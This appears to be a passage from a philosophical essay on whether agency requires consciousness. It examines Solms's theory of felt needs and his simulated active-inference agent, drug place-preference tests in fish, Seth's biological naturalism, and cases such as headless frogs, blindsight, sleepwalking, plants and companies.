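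*Towards a comparative science of emotion* describes the brainstem theory as a distinctly minority view and says that researchers more often regard upper brainstem activity as enabling consciousness. It adds that the evidence doesn't rule out that the upper brainstem is sufficient for some kinds of experience. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* is more critical. It describes strong evidence for a consensus that people need a cortex to have experiences, and calls some arguments for feelings below the cortex overreaching. Merker relied partly on the behaviour of rats with brain lesions, and later concluded that the midbrain was both necessary and sufficient for consciousness. But if the rats had little more than a midbrain left, their behaviour shows at most that a midbrain is sufficient, not that it is necessary, and it shows that only if the behaviour is a sign of experience.

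If feeling does require a cortex, Solms could still be right that feeling guides action when reflexes fail, but fewer animals would have feelings. Bees, for example, have no cortex. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argue that insects are conscious because a part of their brains called the central complex does much the same job as the midbrain structures in Merker's theory, so their argument depends on that theory.

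### Animals that return for drugs

Other evidence for feelings comes from what animals choose. In a typical experiment, researchers put a fish in a tank whose two halves look different and note which half it prefers. They then give it a drug several times in the other half. If it later spends more time there than before, with no drug available, it has acquired a *conditioned place preference*. Zebrafish acquire such preferences when given cocaine and several other drugs.

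An animal that returns to a place where it found food may just be following an instinct to seek nutrients. Solms and colleagues argue that cocaine is different because it has no nutritional value and natural selection did not prepare zebrafish to look for it. The obvious explanation is that the fish like how it feels. The researchers add that vertebrates have separate brain circuits for eating out of hunger and eating for taste, and that people associate eating for taste with pleasure.

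At a 2024 conference on non-human consciousness in Kathmandu, the organisers informally polled the invited experts on which single test gave the most compelling evidence that a non-human agent is conscious. This test got the most votes, though Solms and colleagues don't claim that the poll identified the best test.

The main difficulty is that drugs such as cocaine act on the brain systems through which animals learn what to repeat, so they might strengthen a habit of going to one side of the tank without causing any pleasure. Something similar seems to happen in people. In 1991 R. J. Lamb and colleagues reported that former heroin addicts would press a lever thousands of times for an injection of morphine, even at a dose whose effects they rated the same as a placebo's. The men were conscious and may have had feelings too slight to report. But a drug can evidently keep people working for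 it without producing a feeling they can identify, so the fish's return to one side of the tank is weaker evidence of pleasure than it first appears.

### A simulated agent that has to estimate its needs

If creatures use feeling to rank their needs when they are uncertain, perhaps engineers could build a machine that feels. Solms and colleagues are developing a computer program with this aim. It controls a simulated body in a simple virtual world and has to meet three competing needs to "survive".

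The program has no direct access to its body or surroundings, so it must estimate how hungry its body is, much as it estimates where food is. At each step, one part of the simulation sends it a limited set of observations, and the program sends back an action. These observations and actions form its Markov blanket, the set of variables that makes its internal states statistically independent of external ones.

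It chooses actions by *active inference*, a method that gives each possible plan a score and favours plans with low scores. In a standard version,

score = risk + ambiguity

*Risk* is how far the observations expected from a plan differ from those the agent prefers, such as signs of a full stomach. *Ambiguity* is how little the expected observations would reveal about the true state of the body and the world. The agent ranks its needs by comparing their estimated levels and the opportunities to meet them. It changes its plans as its confidence in them rises or falls. Solms and colleagues propose that these changes in confidence are the physical basis of the agent's affect.

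They then describe how the agent could come to behave like a zebrafish that returns for cocaine, and what they think would follow:

1. The agent reaches a place with signals that used to precede the relief of a need, say thirst.
2. It infers that it can reduce its thirst there, so it ranks thirst above its other needs and stays nearby.
3. The inference is wrong, because the signals no longer lead to water. The agent can make this mistake only because its estimate of its needs is separate from the actual state of its body.
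4. Since the Markov blanket cuts it off from the facts, it has to act on its own uncertain estimates, which also depend on its individual history. In this sense, its estimates are *subjective*.
5. From the agent's point of view, the thirst is bad, differs in kind from hunger, and is the most important need at that moment.
6. A feeling just is a subjective state that is good or bad, has a distinct quality and takes priority over others. So the agent could plausibly have feelings, including a feeling of choosing freely, although the program is deterministic.

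The paper reports no measurements of this. Its key statement about behaviour is a prediction that the agent "would show" the preference, and the steps appear under the heading "Interpretation of putative results". The conclusion that "we can create" agents of this kind therefore rests on an argument about the design, not an experiment.

Solms and colleagues refer readers to Hodson, Grimbly and colleagues (2023), in *Sophisticated Learning*, for an early version of the design. That study did run an experiment, but on a different question, namely how long a simulated agent survived using different methods of learning and planning. The agent moved around a grid of 100 squares, looking for food, water and a place to sleep. Their positions changed with the season, which the agent could find out by visiting a hill. It "died" if it went more than 22 steps without food, 20 without water or 25 without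 sleep. By the fortieth attempt, the agent survived for about 41 steps on average with the study's new method, compared with 38 with the method it was adapted from and 30 with a version of reinforcement learning.

The agent in that study had no uncertainty about its own needs, though a footnote mentions uncertain needs as a possible direction for future work. The study shows that a program can balance three needs, but it does not test uncertainty about needs, on which the argument for feeling depends.

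Two later studies by members of the same group do include that feature. In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) gave an agent unreliable readings of its hunger, thirst and suffocation, each on a six-level scale. In one version, every reading was right 65% of the time. In another, the reading for whichever need seemed most urgent was right 90% of the time and the others about 57%, which kept total accuracy the same. The agent survived to the end of 41% of its trials in the second version, compared with 20% in the first. When the extra accuracy went to the *least* urgent need, the agent did worse than with equal accuracy.

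An agent that doesn't know exactly what it needs can benefit from concentrating on its most urgent need. Grimbly and colleagues call this "attention", but say they mean the word in a narrow, operational sense. They make no claim about feeling and did not test for place preference.

Their follow-up, *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026), compared two ways of giving priority to a need. One was again to make readings of the urgent need more reliable. The other was to strengthen the agent's preference for whatever would relieve the need, such as water when it seemed thirsty. The ordinary agent survived for 56% of an episode on average. More reliable readings raised this to 83%, stronger preferences to 67% and both together to 94%, though the effect of preferences alone was uncertain. On 72 further layouts of the grid, both methods helped on average. Grimbly and colleagues conclude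 that reproducing an animal's behaviour in a model isn't enough to show which mechanism the animal uses. For the same reason, we cannot infer that an agent feels its needs from how well it ranks them.

### Would the agent feel anything?

Solms and colleagues move too quickly from something being bad for an organism to its feeling bad. They call the badness of an oxygen shortage in a burning building "subjective" because it is bad for the animal inside but not for the universe. A drought is also bad for a tomato plant but not for the universe, and it doesn't follow that the plant feels anything.

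They acknowledge that they are using "subjective" in a limited sense here, and they rely on the Markov blanket to supply the rest. The plant doesn't estimate how dry it is, whereas their agent does and can be wrong. This is a real difference, but false estimates of one's own state don't seem to require experience either. An electric car cannot measure the charge in its battery directly, so its software infers the charge from readings such as voltage and current, and may also calculate how large its error is likely to be. The software can limit the car's power to save charge, or use charge to cool the battery. Sometimes the estimate is wrong and the car stops on the motorway when its software shows charge remaining, but few people would conclude that the car had felt anything.

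*Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework* (2024) describes a program even closer to the one Solms and colleagues are developing. The program keeps a simulated body alive by finding "food" and a "friend", and must infer its own hidden "motivation state" from the signals it receives. The paper calls these terms illustrative, since the agent is just a disembodied computation.

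Solms and colleagues expect readers to object that their agent's reward signal has simply gone wrong, as the programmers knew it could. They reply that one can describe human addiction the same way, and that evolution has programmed people too. We can never observe another creature's feelings, so we can only look at its behaviour and ask whether the mechanism behind it is a reasonable basis for consciousness. Demanding behaviour with no mechanism or program behind it would mean treating consciousness as something outside science.

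This answers anyone who thinks that a mechanism rules out feeling. But a critic can accept that every feeling has a mechanism and still ask why *this* mechanism should produce one. We already know that people with addictions have feelings, because we are people and can talk to one another about them. We have no comparable evidence for the program.

Solms and colleagues also compare the agent with a zombie. They say that a zombie, which feels no uncertainty, would notice that the "cocaine" contained no nutrition and stop going back. That would be true of a zombie with accurate information, but one with the same poor information and uncertain estimates as the agent would make the same mistake. Solms and colleagues would have to show that such a zombie is impossible, since the critic has in mind uncertainty that nobody feels.

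Solms and colleagues think an affective zombie, which would have the functions of feeling without any experience, is impossible. David Chalmers argued that explaining what a mental process does never automatically explains why there is an experience. Solms and colleagues reply that he had cognitive processes in mind, and that one can imagine vision going on "in the dark" but not feeling. They note that Thomas Nagel also accepts that an affective zombie is impossible. If "feeling" means an experience, this is trivially true, because an unfelt feeling is a contradiction. But then they still have to show that the program has feelings in this sense and not just estimates that do a similar job.

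Solms and colleagues concede that a zombie with a faulty sensor could pass the place-preference test, so they base their case entirely on the mechanism. They also consider the test unnecessary, because an agent that merely drifts from its preferred state and has to infer its condition may also feel something. This position is consistent, but it weakens the purpose of the test, which they had hoped to agree on beforehand so that critics could not change the criteria later. Running the experiment would do little to settle the dispute, because a critic who rejects the step from uncertain estimates to feelings will reject it whether or not the agent returns to the "cocaine".

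### Does feeling require life?

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth agrees with much of this account, including that the brain works by prediction, that emotions are closely connected with regulating the body, and that experience in general has its roots in staying alive. But he defends *biological naturalism*, the view that only living things can be conscious, and doubts that any ordinary computer program could be.

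One of Seth's reasons is that simulating a thing doesn't usually produce it. A computer that simulates a rainstorm does not get wet. Likewise, simulating a body that runs short of oxygen may not make anyone feel short of breath. Seth allows that some simulations are the real thing, since a computer that runs a chess program does play chess. But he says a simulation could be conscious only if consciousness is like chess rather than rain, and that people who expect conscious computers have usually assumed this without arguing for it.

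Seth's positive case begins with a difference between brains and computers. Engineers design computers so that the same software can run on different machines. Brains have no such clean division between what their cells do and what they are. A neuron has to keep itself alive while it sends signals, and some of its apparently spontaneous firing may help prevent damaging chemicals from building up. Seth suggests that the predictions behind our experiences are continuous with the process by which each cell produces itself, called autopoiesis. If so, a program that copied only the predictions might leave out what experience depends on.

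Solms and colleagues quote Seth's remark that robots with bodies could have real but non-biological forms of homeostasis, "but not autopoiesis", and present it as a concession to their view. Seth makes the remark while discussing how having a body might matter, and he concludes overall that a conscious machine would have to be alive in some relevant sense. The remark also concerns physical robots, which really would break down without power, whereas the body of Solms's agent exists only in the simulation. In a footnote, Solms and colleagues cite Karl Friston's simulated soup of particles as proof that engineers can create autopoiesis too, but a simulation cannot persuade someone who denies that simulated life is life.

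Seth admits that his case is inconclusive and may be entirely wrong. Every creature we know to be conscious is alive, so we can't check whether consciousness requires life or just happens to occur with it in these cases. A connection between our feelings and our metabolism might explain why we feel hunger, but it wouldn't show that a metabolism is necessary for feeling it.

Even if Seth is right, it doesn't follow that every living agent is conscious. He says he does not endorse *biopsychism*, the view that all living things are conscious, and he leaves open what distinguishes the conscious ones. One possibility he mentions is that only some organisms need to combine many kinds of information about their bodies and surroundings to survive. He also discusses the biochemist Nick Lane, who goes further and looks for a physical basis of feeling in bacteria. Lane proposes that the voltage across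 a bacterium's membrane gives it a single reading of how well it is doing, which can guide its behavior. But such a reading could guide a bacterium's swimming whether or not the bacterium felt it.

### Which actions would require feeling?

Solms's theory does not support the Consciousness premise, that whatever has needs is conscious. On his account, most needs never reach consciousness, because reflexes and other automatic processes deal with them. A sleeping person's kidneys regulate the salt in the blood, and the heart beats faster or slower as the body requires. Solms and colleagues say an organism feels a need only when uncertainty about how to meet it gives that need priority. A tomato plant that closes its pores in a drought has a need, but the theory gives no reason to think it feels thirsty.

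The theory also doesn't imply that every agent is conscious. When *E. coli* swims towards sugar, it relies on a largely fixed pathway shaped by natural selection, much like the reflexes that Solms contrasts with feeling. Reserving "action" for what an animal does voluntarily when its reflexes have failed would exclude the bacterium's swimming, but it would also exclude much of what animals do by instinct. It would mean giving up the survival-based definition too, under which the bacterium is a standard example of an agent.

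At most, then, the theory supports the narrower claim that flexible and voluntary action requires felt need. The group's own simulations make even this doubtful. The foraging agents that Grimbly and colleagues built estimate uncertain needs, rank them and change course accordingly. If those agents feel nothing, a system can do all this without feeling. To argue that they do feel something, we would need a reason other than their ranking of needs, or the argument would be circular. Solms and colleagues may still be right that feeling gave animals an enormous advantage when their instincts failed them, but that wouldn't show that flexible action requires feeling.

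## Can there be agency without consciousness?

Even if both premises are false, every agent could still be conscious for reasons unrelated to need. A counterexample to the conclusion would have to act without ever being conscious. A defender can reply to any proposed counterexample that it doesn't really act or that it does have experiences. But a defender who says that a bacterium feels something needs a reason to think so, and one who says that it doesn't act has to give up the survival-based definition.

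### The inward side of life

Jonas held that every organism, even the simplest, has an inward side and some degree of awareness, perhaps an infinitesimal one. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), he pointed out that each of us is a living body and knows from the inside what it is for such a body to feel and strive. A bodiless being that understood only mathematics and physics could describe every process in an amoeba, but Jonas thought it would miss that the amoeba is alive and concerned to stay alive. He also argued that, because an unbroken line of ancestors connects us to the first cells, any starting point we chose for feeling would be arbitrary.

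If Jonas was right, the bacterium feels something, and the conclusion is true of all living agents. But later members of an unbroken line can have features that earlier ones lacked. Bones developed too gradually for anyone to name the first animal that had them, yet a jellyfish has none. Arguing from an unbroken line would also attribute feeling to the lifeless chemicals from which the first cells gradually developed. Nor does knowing striving from the inside tell us how far we can attribute it to other things, since people also see it in the geometric shapes of Heider and Simmel's film.

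### Mental action and being awake

In *Consciousness and the World* (2000), Brian O'Shaughnessy connected consciousness with action by arguing that being awake depends on directing one's thoughts. It can't depend on moving one's body, since people can be awake while completely paralysed. Because people who are awake direct their thinking, they usually understand why one thought follows another. In a dream, a monster may give way to a football match for no reason the dreamer can see.

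Matthew Soteriou developed a similar view in *The Mind's Construction* (2013), using the example of someone who sets a belief aside for the sake of argument. She has to keep to this restriction as she reasons and recognise that she imposed it herself. Soteriou concluded that this kind of thinking involves awareness of oneself as an agent.

Daydreams are a problem for O'Shaughnessy, because a person who is wide awake can drift from an imaginary match to tonight's dinner and then to a film star. He replied that an intention lies behind each change of scene, but that is hard to believe of every daydream. Even if he and Soteriou are right that whoever is awake is an agent, it doesn't follow that every agent is awake, or conscious in any other way.

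One could argue from an idea of the philosopher Edmund Husserl that agency and consciousness each require the other. Husserl thought that things motivate us as we are conscious of them. Whatever we are conscious of could give us a reason to act. A fierce dog gives us a reason to run, and our own anger gives us a reason to calm down. So perhaps there is no consciousness without agency. Conversely, if agents act only for reasons, and something can be an agent's reason only if the agent is conscious of it, there is no agency without consciousness. This would explain why brushing one's teeth out of habit is an action and snatching one's hand from a fire is only a reflex.

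However, the converse argument is circular. A rise in sugar guides the bacterium's swimming. Someone who says this rise is only a cause, not a reason, because the bacterium isn't conscious of it has already assumed that only conscious things act.

Consciousness may not require agency either. Lacalli (2023), in *Consciousness and its hard problems*, describes how it could evolve without agency. Suppose two nerve pathways in an animal produce similar behaviour, but one also generates an electromagnetic field that the animal feels. If the field makes the behaviour slightly more useful, natural selection will strengthen that pathway over many generations until the other hardly matters. The sensation then helps cause the behaviour, but individual animals cannot use it to change what they do. Lacalli suggests that, on many theories of consciousness, individuals gain this control only by learning,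 which each generation has to do again.

The example is speculative, because nobody has shown that such fields produce sensations. "Agency" here also again means conscious control, not agency in the survival-based sense. A purer case is Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers, from *Mental Reality* (1994), imaginary creatures rooted to the ground that have thoughts and feelings about the weather but no capacity for behaviour. O'Shaughnessy could reply that they still direct their thoughts. Either way, these examples concern whether consciousness requires agency, and they leave open whether agency requires consciousness.

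Doctors infer consciousness from action. They diagnose a patient with severe brain damage as minimally conscious if the patient sometimes follows commands, and as unresponsive if the patient opens their eyes but otherwise shows only reflexes. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues asked a woman diagnosed as unresponsive to imagine playing tennis, and then to imagine walking through her house. Her brain activity was indistinguishable from that of healthy volunteers doing the same. Many researchers took this as evidence that she was conscious, though the neurologist Lionel Naccache has warned that the cortex may be able to produce complex behaviour without consciousness. The inference is persuasive because she had a human brain, and healthy people who follow such instructions are conscious. We can't make the same inference about a bacterium, because we know of no similar creature whose consciousness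 we can take for granted.

### Agents that are conscious by definition

In *Biological Agency*, Brizio and Tirassa (2016) defend a "radically subjectivist" account of agency. They define an agent as a conscious organism that lives in a situation and keeps trying to make it more to its liking. This definition excludes thermostats and computers. It also excludes a mosquito that follows the heat and carbon dioxide from a person's body, because they believe the mosquito is aware of nothing.

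The definition makes the conclusion true, but only by restricting the word "agent". Brizio and Tirassa say they will work out the consequences of subjectivity rather than argue for its importance, because they doubt that any argument would change their opponents' minds. But one of their examples suggests an argument. A gazelle that usually drinks from a river may see it as an escape route when a lion is chasing it, since the lion might be reluctant to cross. Whether the gazelle makes for the water depends on how near the lion is, where the herd is and whether its young are safe. No nervous system could store a separate response for every such combination, so the gazelle has to grasp what each thing means in the whole situation, and on their view only a conscious creature can do that.

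Flying insects prepare to land when the pattern below them expands, and to take off when something above them expands. Brizio and Tirassa claim that an insect can't tell a falling rose petal from a newspaper swung at it.

The gazelle needs a flexible way of combining information, perhaps a model of the world like the one Adlam and colleagues require, but such a model doesn't have to be conscious. We can't infer from the gazelle's flexibility that it has feelings without evidence that this kind of flexibility requires experience.

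### Learning as a marker of consciousness

In *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019), Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka look for a capacity whose presence would show that consciousness had already evolved, and they choose *unlimited associative learning*. An animal with this capacity can learn that a red light and a tone together mean food although neither does alone. It can connect two events separated in time, build one association on another, and change its behaviour when something that used to be good for it becomes bad. It can do all this with stimuli its ancestors never encountered and movements they never made.

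Ginsburg and Jablonka support their choice by listing features that most researchers associate with consciousness. These include agency and a distinction between self and other. They also include perceiving many properties as one object, attending selectively, holding information over time, and valuing some outcomes more than others. Ginsburg and Jablonka argue that open-ended learning requires all of these features, so an animal capable of it is probably conscious. By this standard, most vertebrates are conscious, as are many arthropods, including honeybees, and some molluscs, such as octopuses.

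An experiment that Robert Clark and Larry Squire published in 1998 gives some support to this idea. While volunteers watched a silent film, the researchers played a tone and then blew a puff of air at the volunteers' eyes, so that they could learn to blink at the tone. The researchers also played a second sound that never came before a puff. When the tone was still playing as the puff arrived, volunteers learned to blink at the right sound whether or not they had noticed the pattern. When a silence of up to a second separated the tone from the puff, only those who had noticed the pattern learned to do so.

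But the people who missed the pattern were still conscious, since they heard the tone and felt the puff. The experiment suggests that some kinds of human learning require awareness of how two events are related, and people can be phenomenally conscious without this awareness. It doesn't show that bees, which can also learn when there is a gap between two events, do so in the same way.

If the marker is reliable, everything capable of open-ended learning is conscious, but this would show that every agent is conscious only if nothing else could act. *E. coli* is not capable of such learning. Ginsburg and Jablonka think that consciousness first appeared in animals around the time of the Cambrian explosion, more than 500 million years ago. Single-celled organisms were swimming towards food long before then, and some animals may have been crawling in search of it. If those organisms were agents,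 the theory counts against the claim that every agent is conscious.

### A frog without a brain

The German physiologist Eduard Pflüger put acid on the skin of frogs whose heads he had cut off. Such a frog wipes off the acid with the nearest hind foot. If the experimenter removes that foot, the frog tries unsuccessfully with the stump, becomes restless and may then use the other foot. In *Die sensorischen Functionen des Rückenmarks der Wirbelthiere* (1853), Pflüger argued that the spinal cord itself has sensation, because a simple reflex would have repeated the same useless movement, whereas the frog seemed to be trying to get rid of the acid.

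The philosopher Hermann Lotze replied that the frog had learned suitable movements while it still had a brain. In his view, intelligence had helped to shape these movements, but learning them had altered the frog's nervous system so that, after the operation, the right stimulus could produce them mechanically, without intelligence. Pflüger's supporters could answer that no frog had practised wiping off acid after losing a foot.

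*The curious case of the decapitated frog* (2018), the philosopher Alexander Klein's history of this dispute, explains why the dispute mattered. Pflüger's English ally George Henry Lewes regarded purposive behaviour as a mark of consciousness. If he was right, the headless frog is conscious. Anyone who finds that absurd can reject his view, but then can't infer that an animal is conscious just because it behaves purposively.

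Later experiments made both sides' positions harder to defend. In 1869 Friedrich Goltz slowly heated water containing a frog without a brain. It sat still until it died, whereas an intact frog struggled to escape. Goltz concluded that the brainless frog felt nothing. But the operation might have removed its sensitivity to gradual warming and left other sensations, much as a blind person can still hear. In 1980 O. I. Fukson and colleagues found that a frog whose spinal cord had been cut off from its brain could wipe an irritant from its front leg with a hind foot. It aimed correctly even when they moved the front leg, which showed that the spinal cord can do more than trigger a fixed movement.

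When someone with a complete spinal injury is pricked on the leg, the leg may pull away even though the person reports feeling nothing. This is good evidence that the *person* doesn't feel the pinprick, but a follower of Pflüger could say that the spinal cord below the injury has feelings it can't report. That reply is consistent, but it implies that the patient has become two subjects of experience, which we don't need to suppose to explain the leg's movement.

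The headless frog is less clearly an agent. Its wiping protects its skin and varies with the circumstances, so it resembles an action much more than a Parkinsonian tremor does. But Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to act as a whole, and the frog can no longer find food or water. Someone who thinks that agency requires consciousness can therefore say that Pflüger was studying a surviving part of an agent, but they then have to explain what the frog lacks apart from consciousness. They could reasonably answer that it lacks overall coordination, though bacteria have overall coordination.

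### Actions that people do not notice

D.F. suffered brain damage from carbon monoxide poisoning in 1988. She could still see colours and textures, but she couldn't recognise objects by their shape. In 1991 Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues showed her a slot that they could turn to different angles. When they asked her to match its angle by turning a card in her hand, without reaching towards the slot, she did little better than chance. When they asked her to post the card through the slot, she began turning it to the right angle as she reached and usually succeeded.

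Goodale and Milner concluded that the brain processes vision for action separately from vision for perception, and that vision for action can work without conscious experience. D.F.'s failure to match the angle doesn't prove that she had no experience of it, since she might have experienced it in a way that let her post a card but not judge the angle. In related tests she adjusted her grip to the width of objects she couldn't describe, but touch may have helped. In 2012 Thomas Schenk reported that her grip no longer matched an object's size when she had nothing to touch at the end of the reach, though Milner and Goodale dispute his interpretation.

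T.N.'s case seems more extreme. Two strokes had destroyed the primary visual cortex on both sides of his brain, and he normally walked with a stick. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues asked him to walk along a corridor without it. He did not know that they had placed boxes and other obstacles there. He walked round all of them, and afterwards he was unaware of having seen anything or even changed course. Responding to visual stimuli without seeming to see them is called *blindsight*.

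The philosopher Ian Phillips argued in 2021 that blindsight is weak conscious vision. People with very faint experiences may be reluctant to say they saw anything. Suppose, with invented figures, that the visual evidence in a patient's brain varies around an average of 1 when there is a faint shape and 0 when there isn't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If he has to choose which of two moments contained the shape and picks the one with stronger evidence, he will be right about 76% of the time. If he says he saw something only when the evidence exceeds 2.5, he will report the shape only about 7% of the time it is there. He will seem to have blindsight, but he may just be cautious about what he calls seeing.

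Phillips's point is a good reason not to treat "I saw nothing" as proof that a patient had no visual experience, and some patients with blindsight do report a vague shadow or a sense that something moved. But the evidence in this example is only a quantity that affects what the patient does, and the calculation would be the same if none of it were conscious. T.N. also reported nothing at all, but nobody checked what he experienced as he passed each box, so his walk doesn't establish that vision can guide action unconsciously. Still, it is hard to see why a man who was dimly aware of the boxes would not know that he had walked round them.

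Sleepwalkers can do much more complicated things. In 1987 a Canadian, Kenneth Parks, drove about 23 kilometres to the home of his wife's parents and attacked them, killing his mother-in-law. The jury acquitted him after experts testified that he had been sleepwalking, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the verdict in 1992. In law, his behaviour was involuntary, so in the relevant sense he had not acted. But to drive that far, he must have steered round bends and responded to the road. By Frankfurt's test, on which agents guide their movements as they unfold, a sleepwalking driver seems to act.

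It is also unclear whether sleepwalkers are unconscious. In 2000 Claudio Bassetti and colleagues published a brain scan of a young man who was sleepwalking. Parts of his frontal and parietal cortex were less active than in normal wakefulness, but another part of his cortex was more active than in ordinary deep sleep. In 2009 Delphine Oudiette and colleagues reported on interviews with adult patients who had sleepwalking or night terrors. About seven in ten remembered at least one dreamlike experience from an episode, such as fleeing an imaginary fire. So someone who doesn't remember an episode may still have felt something during it.

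Even if we set aside these doubts, D.F., T.N. and sleepwalkers would not refute the conclusion, because they are all people who have conscious experiences. At most, they do something without being conscious of what guides it or, in the sleepwalker's case, without being conscious at the time. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) distinguishes the claim that consciousness is necessary for *exercising* agency on a particular occasion from the claim that it is necessary for having the *capacity* for agency at all. These cases count against the first claim. The claim that every agent is conscious is about capacity, so only an agent that never has experiences could refute it.

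The patients still matter because they weaken a common reason for accepting the conclusion, namely the belief that only experience could guide a hand to a slot or a man round a box. If unconscious processes can do this, perhaps they could also guide a whole creature. A defender of the conclusion can reply that D.F. consciously decided to post the card and T.N. consciously decided to walk, so unconscious vision completed actions that only a conscious being could start. To assess that reply, we need to look at things that apparently never make conscious decisions.

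### Plants that respond and remember

A Venus flytrap closes if an insect touches the sensitive hairs on its trap twice within about 20 seconds. One touch usually has no effect, so the plant must keep some trace of it until the next. Requiring two touches prevents the trap from closing whenever a raindrop hits a hair. A trapped insect supplies the plant with nitrogen that the soil lacks. The flytrap can use each trap several times, its cells have boundaries, and catching insects helps it survive. It therefore meets all four parts of the survival-based definition about as well as *E. coli* does.

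Many biologists would have denied that the flytrap acts. According to *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, the idea that plants only feed, grow and reproduce goes back to Aristotle, and later biologists tied behaviour to voluntary movement and a nervous system. Those requirements would also exclude the bacterium. A better reason for doubt is that each trap responds locally, so the plant may not be acting as a whole. But many of a plant's responses affect all of it. For instance, when its roots are in dry soil, chemical signals help close pores in leaves far above.

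The other reply is that plants are conscious. Monica Gagliano, who defends this possibility, repeatedly dropped potted *Mimosa* plants a short distance. The plants folded their leaves at first but soon stopped. They still folded them when she shook the pots, which she took as evidence that they had learned to ignore harmless drops and were not just exhausted. The plant biologist Lincoln Taiz objects, in Technology Networks' *The case against plant consciousness*, that the shaking was much more violent than the drops. The plants' sensors could have become less responsive and still reacted to the stronger stimulus.

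In 2016 Gagliano and colleagues also reported that pea seedlings had learned to associate the airflow from a fan with light, and that most later grew towards where the airflow predicted light. Taiz objects that this work lacked adequate controls. In 2020 Kasey Markel repeated the experiment with more seedlings and did not find the effect. Even a successful replication would have shown only simple associative learning, well short of the open-ended learning that Ginsburg and Jablonka use as a marker of consciousness.

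*Plants Neither Possess nor Require Consciousness* (Taiz, Alkon and colleagues, 2019) relies on criteria that Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt derived from the brains and behaviour of many kinds of animal. Only vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods (such as octopuses) meet them. Taiz and his co-authors put the chance that plants are conscious at "effectively nil", according to Science News' *Plants don’t have feelings and aren’t conscious, a biologist argues* (2019). Gagliano answers that scientists who assume consciousness comes only from brains may be starting from a mistake (quoted in Mongabay's *Are plants conscious?*, 2019).

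She is right that criteria based on animals could miss a very different kind of consciousness. *Awareness and integrated information theory identify plant meristems* goes further, arguing that plants have something that functions like a brain. It cites experiments by the Indian scientist Jagadish Chandra Bose, who found that the tissue that carries sugar through a plant also conducts electrical signals, at 12 to 40 centimetres a second. But fast signals would not show that a plant feels anything, since telephone lines carry them too.

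*G. T. Fechner (1848): Plants as sentient living beings* suggests that plants may act because they are highly sensitive, without needing anything like thought. This sensitivity doesn't involve experience if it means only that plants detect small changes, and if it means feeling, we need evidence that plants feel. Mallatt and colleagues, in a reply summarised in *Plant emotion revisited*, point out that all organisms direct their behaviour at goals and that processes without consciousness can explain this. Plants are therefore a fairly strong counterexample to the claim that agency requires consciousness, at least for anyone who accepts that bacteria act, but they don't settle the question because we have no independent test of whether a plant has experiences.

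### Companies as agents

Companies are a different kind of test because we know in detail how they work. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit say that an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and the capacity to act on both to change its surroundings when the two don't match. A company can meet these conditions. It has official beliefs about its market and official aims, and it issues contracts and orders to achieve those aims.

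List and Pettit argue that a company's beliefs can't always be just those of most of its directors. Suppose three directors agree to buy a guard for a machine if, and only if, the machine is dangerous and the guard would make it safe.

| | Is the machine dangerous? | Would the guard make it safe? | Should the company buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
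| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but the majority views are inconsistent with each other. If the company adopted all of them, it would hold that the machine is dangerous and that the guard would work, yet refuse to buy the guard. The board could avoid this by voting only on the first two questions and deriving the answer to the third from those results. The company would then buy a guard that two of its three directors think it shouldn't buy. List and Pettit conclude that a group has to form its own attitudes to be rational over time, although it does so entirely through its members.

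In "What Is It Like to Be a Group Agent?" (2018), List argued tentatively that a company, even if it is an agent, has no conscious experience. He used *integrated information theory*, which holds that a system is conscious to the degree that its parts form a whole that can't be reduced to those parts working separately. The neurons in a director's brain affect one another constantly and in great detail, whereas directors affect one another mainly through talk and documents, which carry far less information. The theory also holds that when one system contains another, only the more integrated one is conscious, which would make the directors conscious but not the company.

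This argument depends on a theory that many neuroscientists reject. In 2015, by contrast, Eric Schwitzgebel argued that if consciousness depends on physical organisation, the United States is probably conscious, because its citizens and institutions exchange huge amounts of information and respond to threats in a coordinated way. He acknowledged that this sounds strange. Most people would sooner give up the claim that every agent is conscious than accept that a country or a plumbing firm has feelings.

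A defender can say that only the directors act, and that "the company decided" is shorthand for what they did together. This is plausible for a firm of two friends, but less so for the board in the example, which commits the company to something that most of its members oppose. As Semler observes, a defender could also point out that companies *contain* conscious people. The claim would then be that every agent either is conscious or has conscious parts. This weaker claim needs an explanation of why the parts have to be conscious, because the voting procedure would give the same result if three computer programs supplied the answers.

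### Could an agent without experience act morally?

Semler discusses an imaginary robot that has no experiences but has whatever other abilities we can build into it. She argues that it could be a *moral* agent, one that acts for moral reasons and can be responsible for what it does. If she is right, something without experiences could be an agent.

Semler first argues that the mental states required by the standard account of action need not feel like anything. Someone's belief that Switzerland is a country need not feel like anything, even when it leads her to take her passport to Zurich. A teacher can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without feeling a craving for it. Intending to raise one's arm need not feel like anything either. Some philosophers define desire in terms of pleasure, but Semler replies that if satisfying a desire *causes* pleasure, the desire and the pleasure must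 be different things.

These examples show that conscious people can have particular beliefs, desires and intentions without an accompanying feeling. It doesn't follow that a being with no experiences at all could have them. John Searle argued that an unconscious state counts as mental only if it could in principle become conscious. This condition would rule out the robot's states because the robot, unlike the traveller, could never think consciously about Switzerland. Semler can answer that the leading theories of belief don't include Searle's condition. Some identify beliefs with internal representations, some with patterns of behaviour, and others with states that have the right causes and effects. On any of these theories, something that feels nothing could have beliefs.

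Moral agency also requires moral concepts, and here it seems more plausible that experience matters. A being that has never been in pain might not understand what is wrong with causing it. Semler accepts that such a being would lack part of the concept of pain, but argues that it could still know that people try to avoid pain, what tends to cause it and how it affects them, and that this would be enough for it to know what it ought to do. She compares the being to a blind person who uses a device to identify colours. That person has never seen red, but it would be odd to say that they have no concept of it.

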